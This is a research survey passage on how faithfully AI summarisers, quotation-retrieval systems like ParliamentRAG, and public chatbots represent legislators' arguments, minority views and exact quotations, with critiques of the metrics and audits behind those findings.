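BERTScore is almost the same for all four summaries. The entailment score, which reflects how well the transcript supports each sentence, is higher for Haiku's summary of the first debate than for Sonnet's. But only 19% to 53% of provisions kept their balance, and in Haiku's summary of the second debate no provision came within 0.1 of its original strength.

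Two of the measures were less useful. D-preferability consistency was perfect for every summary, but only because no provision met the test for acceptance. The average pro-con ratio can hide errors that cancel out. In the first debate, Sonnet's average was within 0.01 of the transcript's, although Sonnet did not keep the balance of argument for about three-quarters of the provisions.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the strengths of seven provisions from the second debate, which concerned a resolution on the internal market and globalisation.

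| Provision | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Sonnet's summary | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Haiku's summary | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Both summaries make all seven provisions look more popular than they were. If the models had dropped arguments at random, some provisions should have looked less popular.

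Provision 15 called on the European Commission and the member states to continue the Better Regulation programme and to report on its progress. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.89 in Haiku's summary and 0.54 in Sonnet's. Haiku's summary had three supporting arguments and one attack, a complaint by Kyriacos Triantaphyllides that the report favoured large companies and could worsen social inequality. One of the supporting arguments was a sentence about what "the consensus seemed to be". Sonnet's summary had five supporting arguments and six attacks. It kept Triantaphyllides's complaint and added his figures on global inequality, Godfrey Bloom's case against state aid, and Andreas Mölzer's argument that the EU must limit the number of people whom globalisation harms. Haiku's summary did not show that Bloom's and Mölzer's objections had counted against the provision.

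### Weaknesses in the method

The low figures for balance consistency are partly due to the cut-off at 0.5. Sonnet's small shift from 0.47 to 0.54 on provision 15 counts as a reversal, while its shift from 0.60 to 0.90 on provision 16 counts as a success, even though it turns modest support into near-unanimity. A provision at exactly 0.50 keeps its balance only if the summary also gives exactly 0.50, so even 0.52 fails. Four of the seven provisions in the table are at 0.50, at least after rounding. ε-accuracy is the better guide because it counts the small shift on provision 15 as a success and the large one on provision 16 as a failure. By that measure, Sonnet's summaries preserved the balance on about half of the provisions in one debate and 40% in the other.

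The formula also makes long debates look more evenly balanced than short ones. Suppose 40 arguments support a provision and 20 attack it, each with a strength of 0.2. Each side's combined strength is nearly 1, so the provision's strength is only 0.51. A summary that kept exactly a tenth of each side, four supports and two attacks, would raise that to 0.62 and fail on ε-accuracy. Some of the apparent gain in support may come from shortening the debate. Shortening can't explain provision 15 in Haiku's summary, where slight opposition became strong support.

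The rules for building the two graphs also differ. An argument in the transcript can support or attack only earlier arguments, while any sentence in a summary can support any other, and two sentences can support each other. This difference has a large effect on provision 15. If the arguments listed for it had all stayed at 0.2, Haiku's three supports and one attack would give a strength of 0.64, well below the reported 0.89. Sonnet's five supports and six attacks would give 0.47, the same as in the debate. Sonnet selected a well-balanced set of arguments about the provision, and its supposed reversal therefore comes from links among the summary's sentences.

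Those links depend on labels that are often wrong. To test the labelling, three people with expertise in EU politics classified 481 pairs of arguments. Two of them judged each pair, and the third settled disagreements. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched their labels on 68% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 74%, but the researchers used Haiku to save money. The annotators agreed with each other on only 76.6% of pairs. Their kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. No program could therefore score much higher against these labels.

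Some of the labels for provision 15 look doubtful. Bloom's remarks about state aid counted as an attack, and a sentence in which Zuzana Roithová describes the report as a response to growing problems in the internal market counted as support, but neither has much to do with the Better Regulation programme. A few such mistakes would make little difference in a transcript with more than a hundred arguments, but in a short summary they can easily shift the balance between support and attack for a provision.

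The researchers also tested starting strengths of 0.15 and 0.25 in place of 0.2. Balance consistency still ranged only from 0.19 to 0.60, and Sonnet still did better than Haiku. However, two debates are a small sample, and the researchers did not score any summaries written by people, so it is hard to know how much balance a competent human summary would lose on the same scale. The percentages are therefore less convincing than the lists of arguments behind them, which an editor could use to find and restore a missing objection.

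### Public consultations and minority views

There is more evidence on summaries of public opinion, because governments have started to use language models to process consultations with thousands of replies. Unlike political speakers, the people who write these replies seldom answer each other, but a summary can lose an unpopular objection in much the same way.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the benchmark in which summaries represented people less well if they felt they were in a minority, also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on how AI had changed people's lives, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt alone had written only that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, which many others also thought. Another person argued that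 tariffs help to restart conversations about race, without realising how rare that argument was. Legislatures have more reason to worry about losing unusual opinions, since an objection that only one member raises may still be a good one.

A summary may also report correctly how many people oppose a proposal but leave their reasons unclear. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on an American proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Each model had to classify whether a comment supported the proposal and identify its main argument. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models identified the commenter's side correctly 91% to 96% of the time.

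The models agreed far less about the arguments. Even after software had grouped labels with similar meanings, all four models chose the same main argument for only 1.4% of comments, and for 78% they gave three or four different ones. For example, a convenience store worker objected that fixed stock levels would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden" and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled it "Inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, but an official reading a list of such labels might take the first to be about fairness to small shops and the second to be about spoiled food.

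A fixed list of 17 categories drawn up by nutrition researchers raised full agreement to 30%, but the models still matched the human choice of category only 41% to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues argue that many comments make several points at once, so the list hides the disagreement without resolving it. They recommend running several models and sending a person the comments on which they differ. In a trial with 40 comments, a single human annotator revised 21 labels after seeing the models' suggestions, and 9 of the new labels expressed an idea that none of the models had first proposed. Another annotator might have revised different labels.

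The Canadian government used language models to sort the replies to its consultation on AI strategy, and officials reviewed the results. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the government acknowledged that it had copied or paraphrased parts of its report from the models' output. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared 5,253 submissions on two topics, education and trust, with the official six-sentence summary for each topic. A program scored every submission by its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary. Mahajan counted submissions as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average.

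About 16% of the submissions fell below that line. This figure means little by itself, because about 16% of scores in any roughly bell-shaped distribution lie more than one standard deviation below the average. The differences between groups of submissions matter more. The share below the line was 88% among submissions that distrusted technology and its oversight, 79% among those that criticised educational technology, and zero among those about building public trust in AI or about skills for the digital economy.

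Mahajan concludes that the summaries excluded dissent, but the results are mixed. Fewer than 1% of the submissions that were sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, while half of those that wanted transparency and regulation did. The scores measure similarity of meaning, so a critic's submission could score well against a sentence that takes the opposite view. Because officials edited the text, the study can't show how much of the imbalance came from the models.

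One of the first version's main findings has since changed. In April 2026, Mahajan reported that both official summaries covered the submissions less well than six randomly chosen submissions would have. In a revised abstract, published under the same title on the website The Living Library, the summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model used to compute the similarities. Low scores were still concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted oversight. When a program selected passages from the submissions to match the length of the official summaries, those passages covered the submissions better than the summaries did, so lack of space does not fully explain the gap.

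The identity of the writer can affect how much of an argument a summary preserves. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, took 182 comments on American environmental rules and changed only the writer's name and occupation, which is a strong control because the argument stayed the same. Eight models produced more than 106,000 summaries. When a comment was attributed to a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, its summary preserved less of its meaning and used simpler language. Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent. The experiment was large enough to detect differences of about 0.04 standard deviations, so even a consistent effect could still be small.

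Official tests can easily miss the loss of a rare view. The British government's Consult tool uses AI to find themes in consultation replies and assign each reply to them. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and found it generally good at assigning replies. Digital Government Hub's summary of *Consult Evaluation* gives an F1 score of 0.76 and reports a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. This is good evidence that the tool identifies the most common concerns, but much weaker evidence that it identifies a theme raised by five people, because it could miss all five without changing the order of the leading themes.

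The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes statements that a divided group might endorse. One model drafts the statements, and another predicts how far each participant would agree with them. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but those revised after participants' criticism gave minorities more than their proportional share. A parliament could likewise let members comment on a draft summary, as some already let them suggest corrections to the official record.

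Research on debate summaries should be cautious about adopting consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. A debate summary has to record disagreements that the speakers never settled, and a version everyone could endorse might leave them out.

Another remedy is to have the model work out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that this can improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions, but that smaller models may do the counting poorly. For a debate, the model could first list the arguments for and against each provision, with the speakers' names, and then write the summary from that list. An editor could then see Okoro's point about closures on the list and check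 whether the summary included it.

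## Tests of retrieval systems that quote legislators

A summariser is given a debate, but a system that answers "What did Okoro's party say about the fare cap?" must first find the relevant speeches, and it can fail in four ways. The search may miss Okoro's speech on the cap and return one about bus safety. The system may choose a colleague who mentioned buses only in passing to represent the party. It may alter the words it quotes. Or it may misattribute them, for instance by presenting Okoro's complaint about his own district as party policy, or by listing his current party for a speech he made as a member of another.

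Researchers have so far tested the search and the wording more thoroughly than the choice and labelling of speakers.

### Early tests on assembly minutes

The Tokyo Metropolitan Assembly publishes long minutes of its meetings and a newsletter that summarises the main questions and answers. *Overview of the NTCIR-14 QA Lab-PoliInfo Task* (Kimura, Shibuki and colleagues, 2019) describes a shared task in which research teams competed on the same problem using both sources. Each system received summaries from the newsletter and had to find the first and last sentences of the matching passages in the minutes. The best system reached an F1 of 0.895.

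In a trial run a few months earlier, the best score had been only 0.570. Teams pointed out that other sentences in the minutes meant almost the same as the "correct" ones, so the organisers began to supply the summaries of each question and its answer together, which narrowed the search. Any system that searches parliamentary debates faces this difficulty, because politicians repeat themselves and a search can easily find the right argument in the wrong debate. Slides from QA Lab PoliInfo define the target as the range of speech that a person should read to understand a quotation. Finding that range is harder than finding a passage on the right topic, but it would guard against much of the loss of context that makes exact excerpts misleading.

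By 2023 the contest also asked systems to answer questions. *Overview of the NTCIR-17 QA Lab-PoliInfo-4 Task*, by Ogawa, Kimura and colleagues, describes a task in which systems were given a question from the newsletter and had to find the reply in the minutes and summarise it. The teams then graded 100 answers from each of several entries, along with the newsletter's own summaries. The leading entry's average answer was nearly as good as the newsletter's, but more of its answers were bad. For content, the entry earned the top grade 46 times and the newsletter 47 times. For overall quality, 11 of the entry's answers got the lowest grade, compared with 3 of the newsletter's. The same entry's ROUGE F1 against the newsletter was only 0.32 when the organisers counted content words, even though the graders rated the two about equally on content.

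In a companion task, systems had to spot wrong answers, and a single wrong detail made an answer count as fake. The organisers collected more fake answers through a game. The best system judged 88 of 100 answers correctly, compared with 63 for rejecting every answer. Its developers trained it partly on errors generated by a program, which added or removed "not", replaced words with their opposites, or swapped the person who did something with the person it was done to.

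*QMSum* (2021) pairs each of its 1,808 questions with a summary that answers it. The questions are about 232 English-language meetings, including sessions of parliamentary committees. It tested systems that first locate the relevant part of a meeting and then summarise it. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reported on a contest that added question answering, including questions in Czech about meetings held in English.

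These contests required systems to return summaries and passages, but did not test whether a system could quote a politician verbatim in its own answer.

### How ParliamentRAG builds an answer

Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026), in *Who Speaks Matters*, designed a system called ParliamentRAG to do this for Italy's Chamber of Deputies. Anyone can use it on a public website. At the time of their experiments, in February 2026, it held 40,416 speeches from the legislature that began in October 2022. A typical question asks for the positions of the Chamber's ten parliamentary groups on a policy, and ParliamentRAG answers it in five steps:

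1. It searches 151,073 passages of speech for those closest in meaning to the question. In parallel, it searches for relevant bills and other parliamentary acts, and adds speeches by the deputies who signed them.
2. It ranks the passages by a weighted score.
3. For each group, it picks an "expert", the deputy with the most authority on the topic among those whose passages it found.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, breaks the question into simple points, writes a section on each group and merges the sections into one text. Wherever a quotation belongs, it inserts a placeholder that contains character positions in a speech.
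5. An ordinary program replaces each placeholder with the characters at those positions in the official transcript.

Suppose ParliamentRAG covered the bus debate. The model might write that Okoro set a condition for his support, then insert a placeholder for characters 1 to 82 of his speech. The program would look up those characters and print "I would vote for this bill tomorrow if it paid rural operators for what they lose." Since the model never writes the quoted words, it can't tidy them or replace them with something Okoro might have said.

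The ranking in the second step uses this formula:

score = 0.35 × relevance + 0.25 × salience + 0.20 × coverage + 0.15 × diversity + 0.05 × authority

Salience favours political substance over procedural phrases. Coverage and diversity help groups and speakers that the results would otherwise neglect. Authority depends on the question as well as the deputy:

authority = 0.25 × committees + 0.25 × speeches + 0.20 × legislative acts + 0.15 × profession + 0.10 × education + 0.05 × office held

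On a question about hospitals, a doctor who sits on the health committee and has signed several health bills would score highly for authority. Recent speeches and acts count for more than old ones. Tritella and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement. They gave authority a weight of only 0.05 in the ranking because a higher one might push out deputies who belong to small groups and hold no senior posts.

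### The comparison with NotebookLM

The researchers compared ParliamentRAG with NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents a user uploads. They collected 51 policy topics by surveying 17 Italians interested in politics, then chose 15 that varied in how much they divided people. Both systems then described the groups' positions on each topic. The researchers gave NotebookLM written instructions to follow the principles built into ParliamentRAG's software.

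Six parliamentary journalists, parliamentary staff and policy analysts then rated pairs of answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written each answer. The table gives the automatic measures and some of the experts' average ratings.

| Measure | ParliamentRAG | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation match rate | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Share of groups quoted | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Share of groups with their own section | 0.99 | 1.00 |
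| Average authority of speakers | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Answer quality | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| Clarity | 4.27 | 4.51 |
| Relevance of quotations | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| Coverage of sources | 4.64 | 4.39 |
| Perceived balance | 4.66 | 4.48 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.24 | 4.27 |

The perfect match rate of 1.00 results from the design, because a program that copies text from the transcript can produce a mismatch only if it has a bug. The score confirms that the software works but does not measure how well the system chose its quotations. The 0.02 difference in coverage is tiny, about three of the 150 chances to quote a group (ten groups on each of 15 topics). ParliamentRAG missed a few groups because its search found no passages from them.

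The experts' ratings of the two systems did not differ significantly on any scale after Tritella and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Without one, some gaps will look significant by luck when researchers compare averages on many scales. The largest difference was about a third of a standard deviation. Two experts rated all 15 topics and so supplied 30 of the 67 paired ratings, which makes the sample less informative than ratings from 67 different experts would be.

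Experts preferred ParliamentRAG's coverage of sources by 5.7 to 1. This is the paper's most striking preference figure, but it is less impressive in raw numbers, at about 17 ratings to 3 with the other 47 tied. On answer quality, they preferred NotebookLM in 45% of pairs and ParliamentRAG in 30%.

NotebookLM ran on Gemini 3, a newer and stronger model than GPT-4o, which may explain its better prose. It could not take in the whole parliamentary record, so for each topic the researchers gave it about 150 passages that ParliamentRAG's search had chosen and ranked, mixed with 150 distractor passages about similar topics. If ParliamentRAG's search missed an important speech, NotebookLM did not receive it either, and the comparison couldn't reveal the omission. The researchers acknowledge that the shared passages may explain why the speakers in both sets of answers had almost the same average authority.

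The evaluation therefore does not test the search itself, although a failed search may do the most harm, because nothing in the answer shows that a speech is missing. The Japanese contest of 2019 tested this step by checking whether systems found passages that people had already identified. Researchers could run an Italian version by asking parliamentary journalists to list the most important speeches on each topic, then counting how many ParliamentRAG finds.

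### What the 5% of mismatches could be

Tritella and colleagues argue that a 5% rate of inexact quotations would damage credibility in journalism, but that depends on the kind of error. They required each quotation to match the transcript character for character, so a changed comma would count against NotebookLM as much as an invented sentence. The test itself might have caused some of the mismatches. ParliamentRAG removes procedural phrases from transcripts before searching them. If NotebookLM received the shortened text, an accurately copied quotation that spanned a removed phrase could still fail.

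A model's measured quotation accuracy can depend heavily on how strictly a test defines a match. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of medical question answering, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told 14 models to support each claim with an exact quotation from clinical guidelines. They counted exact matches separately from quotations that differed only in capital letters, symbols or formatting, and from those that marked a cut with an ellipsis. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 44.8% of quotations matched exactly, and 68.7% matched when differences in form were allowed. For the larger Claude Opus 5, the figures were 99.5% and 100%.

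Without a similar breakdown for NotebookLM, nobody can tell how many of its inexact quotations would have misled a reader. A useful report would divide them into changes of form, small changes of wording, changes of meaning, and words with no source. Changes of form could be fixed automatically, while even one quotation containing words with no source could justify withdrawing an answer.

### What a placeholder can guarantee

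A placeholder keeps the wording of a quotation exact but doesn't control where the quotation begins and ends. In the bus example, changing the last character position from 82 to 35 would produce "I would vote for this bill tomorrow". The program would copy this misleading excerpt exactly, so the match rate would still be 1.00.

The text around the quotation has no such guarantee either, because GPT-4o writes the sentences that introduce Okoro, describe his position and connect it with other speakers'. ParliamentRAG's database records who gave each speech, so a program can label the quotation correctly. But when the model merges ten sections into one text, it could move a placeholder next to a sentence about somebody else, or describe a conditional offer as opposition. Tritella and colleagues write that their method ensures "all claims are supported by verifiable evidence", but their automatic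 measures did not check whether each quotation supported the sentence beside it, and the experts rated the quotations only for relevance.

The medical study did check this. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations supported every detail of only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. A language model made these judgements. It agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81), although both annotators were among the study's authors.

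In most failures, the quotation supported part of the claim and the model had added the rest. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised that a pregnant patient should start taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, and the quotation confirmed the dose and purpose but not the starting time. A parliamentary equivalent would be the claim "Okoro opposed the bill because it would close three rural operators without compensation", followed by the quotation "three of them in my district will close". The quotation is real and relevant, but it doesn't show that Okoro opposed the bill or mentioned compensation.

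When a judge model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so the lower figure does not measure truthfulness. The model had usually taken the extra detail from the source but quoted too little of it. Longer claims were harder to support, though the Claude models did worse than GPT-5.4 even on claims of similar length. Explicitly asking for quotations that covered every point of a claim helped most models somewhat.

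A parliamentary system would benefit from such an instruction and from showing the sentences before and after each quotation. ParliamentRAG already stores the position of every passage and links it to the next one, so its developers could show these sentences without any further output from the model. Readers would then see Okoro's condition even if the placeholder had cut it off.

### One deputy for each group

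ParliamentRAG gives each group its own section, led by the group's expert, so that frequent speakers don't dominate. This should work well for small groups, since a party with a handful of deputies gets the same kind of section as the largest. It is less suitable for parties whose members disagree with each other.

Okoro's party might have 60 members, most of whom oppose the fare cap, while ten from city districts support it. If Okoro sits on the transport committee and has signed several bills about buses, he will probably become the party's expert. The section would then present his view first and might not mention the ten. The model can draw on passages from other members, but it receives them in order of their speakers' authority, so a rebel who holds no office and has signed few relevant bills would come late in the list, even though a journalist may be more interested in the rebellion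 than in the party line.

The opposite error is also possible. The deputy who has spent years on a subject and signed the most bills about it may hold an unusual view, and the system would then use the party's least typical member as the main source for the party's position.

The Italian Chamber also has a Mixed Group for deputies who belong to no other group. Its members have no common position for an expert to express. In such a group, Lindqvist, the independent in the bus debate, might be represented by the views of a member she has never agreed with.

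The deputy with the highest authority score becomes the expert, so authority influences this choice far more than its weight of 0.05 in the ranking suggests. The researchers did not test a version without the authority score, so the experiment can't show whether it improved the answers. They also did not ask deputies or party officials whether the chosen experts had represented their groups fairly. A simple check would be to compare each expert's position with how the rest of the group voted.

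Deputies can change groups, which also complicates party labels. ParliamentRAG records the dates of each membership and can check whether a speaker has moved since giving a speech. When it calculates authority, it counts only what a deputy has done as a member of their current group, so that old speeches don't make a recent arrival look like a leading voice of the new party. But a reader who wants to know whether a deputy has changed their mind needs those old speeches, with the party label that applied at the time.

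Parties also change their positions over time. The ranking formula has no term for the date of a speech, although older activity counts for less within the authority score. The system could therefore use an exact, correctly labelled quotation from 2022 to represent a party that had reversed its policy by 2026. It should print the date next to each quotation and give more weight to recent speeches when a user asks about a party's present position.

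### Other ways to secure exact quotations

The simplest alternative to placeholders is to tell a model to copy exactly and have a program check the result. In the medical study, 11 of the 14 models attached an accurate quotation to more than 90% of their claims with no special training. If the program also deletes every quotation that fails a strict search, readers can be as sure as with placeholders that the quoted words appear in the source. However, a strict search also removes some good quotations that differ from the source only by a comma.

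The wording of the instruction seems to matter a great deal. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models that write education plans from transcripts of conversations. Its instructions called for concerns in the parent's own words but did not explicitly require exact copying. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched the transcript, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation. In the medical study, which required exact copying, 97.4% of the same model's quotations passed. The comparison is rough, because the first study used only ten transcripts of spoken Chinese and the medical study used written English guidelines. But a model may well be more likely to tidy speech than a formal document, so developers of parliamentary systems shouldn't assume that "quote the speaker" will produce exact words.

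A loose check on quotations can undo the benefit of a strict instruction. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) includes a program that labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity to a source passage is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the passage were Hale's sentence, "The cap will save the average commuter £400 a year". Replacing "the average" with "every" would give a similarity of about 0.91, so the program would label the false version exact. The program can also reject accurate quotations, because it compares the quotation with the whole passage. A perfect quotation of 50 characters from a passage of 450 could score no more than 0.2. Readers therefore need to know the matching rule to interpret a quotation match rate.

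Another option is to train models to quote. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) introduced two small models from the company Pleias that write literal quotations inside reference tags like those on Wikipedia. The study of parent-teacher interviews found that extra training raised one model's match rate from 25.0% to 81.0%, but two models without the extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, reached 95.0% and 94.4%. Training makes exact quotation more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the output still needs to be checked. Training may be most useful to a parliament that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

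The Pleias developers also wanted their models to shorten quotations to the relevant part. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly aims for citations that are shorter than a sentence but still let a reader verify the answer. Shorter quotations are quicker to check, but in political speech they would have to keep any condition or concession that changes the speaker's position.

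Some commercial services appear to use a method close to placeholders. Anthropic introduced a citation feature for developers in January 2025 without fully documenting how it worked. According to *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, it seems to split the source into pieces beforehand, have the model output a piece's identifier, and then insert the original text. The model can't cut a piece in the middle, but an excerpt can still lose its context if the software split the speech in the wrong place.

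A system can also answer only in quotations. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built one that answers questions about research papers with passages copied from them. They call it "hallucination-free", and it does rule out invented text, but choosing the right words to copy was much harder. On 100 pairs of a question and a section of a paper, the best system's selections reached a word-level F1 of 53.6 out of 100 against those that researchers had marked. That system was a small model trained for the task. The best large language model tested reached 48.7.

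Part of the shortfall arises because a correct selection is hard to define. For one question, the annotators marked only one 92-character sentence in a section of about 4,700 characters, while in another section they marked three-quarters of the text. They also admit that some questions needed more specialised knowledge than they had. People choosing excerpts from a parliamentary debate would probably disagree at least as often, and the speakers would have more at stake.

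### Systems for other parliaments

At least two projects answer questions about debates in the German Bundestag. *Parliamentary debates in The World Avatar* (Mosbach, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a search of speeches with a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. The graph lets the system answer questions that no single passage can, such as which parties most often supported one another. An ordinary RAG system would find a few speeches in which one party praised another and might generalise from them, whereas a database can count every recorded case. The paper presents the system as a proof of concept and lists accuracy and interpretation among the remaining challenges. At the conference PyData (2025), developers presented Bundestag Chat, which lets users ask questions about more than a decade of debates. Chile's Chamber of Deputies has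 planned a similar assistant for its members and officials, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary debate assistant*.

Maltese MPs tabled almost 30,000 written and oral questions to ministers between May 2022 and July 2025, and the parliament publishes the answers only in Maltese. *LLMs and Knowledge Discovery in Low-Resource Language Parliamentary Corpora* (Azzopardi, 2025) describes the PQ Dashboard, which uses Google's open model Gemma 2 to translate this material into English, sort it by subject and link questions that refer to each other. The dashboard does not write answers of its own, so it avoids many of the risks of a chat system.

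Its evaluation was informal. Azzopardi demonstrated it to parliamentary officials, civil servants and former MPs, who liked being able to search in English. Ministerial officials found it useful for keeping new answers consistent with old ones. They also noticed that the translations sometimes missed the exact meaning, usually in stock phrases. For instance, "I inform the Honourable Member that" sometimes lost the word "Member", which is harmless. But the demonstrations were not a systematic search for errors, so they don't measure how often the system mistranslated a figure or a promise.

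Translation also limits what exact matching can do. A program can confirm that a Maltese quotation appears in the record, but the English translation has no original to match. Even if a placeholder inserted the minister's own words, a model would still have to translate them for readers who don't know Maltese. The dashboard shows both languages side by side and links each question to the official version. The people who saw it also wanted it to mark which text came from parliament and which from AI, and to state clearly that the site was not parliament's own.

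## Audits of public AI assistants

People who want to check what a minister said are more likely to ask ChatGPT, Gemini or another general assistant than to use a parliament's own search tool. These assistants answer from their training data and from what they find on the web. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using AI chatbots. About 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

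In an audit, evaluators ask an AI assistant the kind of questions the public asks and grade its answers. This tests the search, the model and the developer's hidden instructions together, but often can't show which of them caused an error. Auditors have compared answers with news articles, election rules and party positions, but apparently not yet with a legislature's transcripts.

### Results from 2026

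Error rates in the audits of 2026 range from about 5% to almost 50%, largely because the auditors asked different questions and defined errors differently. The newest figures come from a study of seven products that Dewey Square Group conducted for a nonprofit in the weeks before the American midterm elections in November. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on the study. In October, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

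Other election audits found more errors. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Forum AI also reported that 90% of those answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but a factually correct answer with a weak source would also fail by that standard. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* notes that Forum AI evaluates AI systems as its business and launched a testing tool with the study, so it benefits if people think assistants need testing.

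These election audits mostly measure factuality, such as whether an assistant gives the correct registration deadline. An assistant could get every deadline right and still misreport what a minister said about them.

An audit of chatbots' answers to news questions comes closer to testing faithfulness, because it checks each answer against a particular article. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes how, over two weeks in February, researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day stories in six regional BBC services. The questions asked for details such as exact figures and the names of sources. Six chatbots gave 12,600 answers. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6% of the time, and Grok 4 was right 95.0%.

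Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the researchers asked for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. If the fall was similar for all the systems, even the best would have scored a little under 80%. Accuracy also varied by language, from 79.3% for questions from the Hindi service to between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five.

The chatbots seldom misread an article they had found. More than 70% of the 1,497 wrong answers happened because the chatbot found nothing relevant or answered from a different source on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one model used an English-language website and answered 10%. An assistant that can't find Okoro's speech on the fare cap might similarly answer from his party's press release, which may leave out his offer to vote for an amended bill. For Hindi questions,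 the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. People who ask about a parliament that works in a language with little text online may also get answers from foreign coverage.

The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small error, such as a wrong attribution. An example from the bus debate would be "Why did Okoro say that the pilot ran only in cities?", when Lindqvist said it. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right answer only 55% of the time. People often half-remember who said something, so this is a serious weakness for questions about politicians.

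The result contrasts with a test that NPR and the company NewsGuard ran in the summer of 2026. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. An assistant can usually find published rebuttals of well-known propaganda, but there is probably no rebuttal to find when a user credits a remark to the wrong MP.

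Asking once may also give a misleading result. The British charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. In its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact found that many of the questions got reliable answers and that no answer repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive civic subjects. But some chatbots presented old information as current, and a few changed their answers from day to day.

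### Quotations in the BBC and EBU audits

None of these results shows how often an assistant misquotes people. The best evidence on that still comes from two audits by broadcasters in 2025.

In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 45 of its journalists graded the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The BBC published the results in February 2025, and Owen (2025) reported that 51% of answers had significant issues of some kind. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were either altered or absent from the article. ChatGPT and Copilot also described Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon as still in office after both had left, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*.

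The second audit, BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), was much larger. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to free versions of the same four assistants. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising, and found a significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most frequent problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

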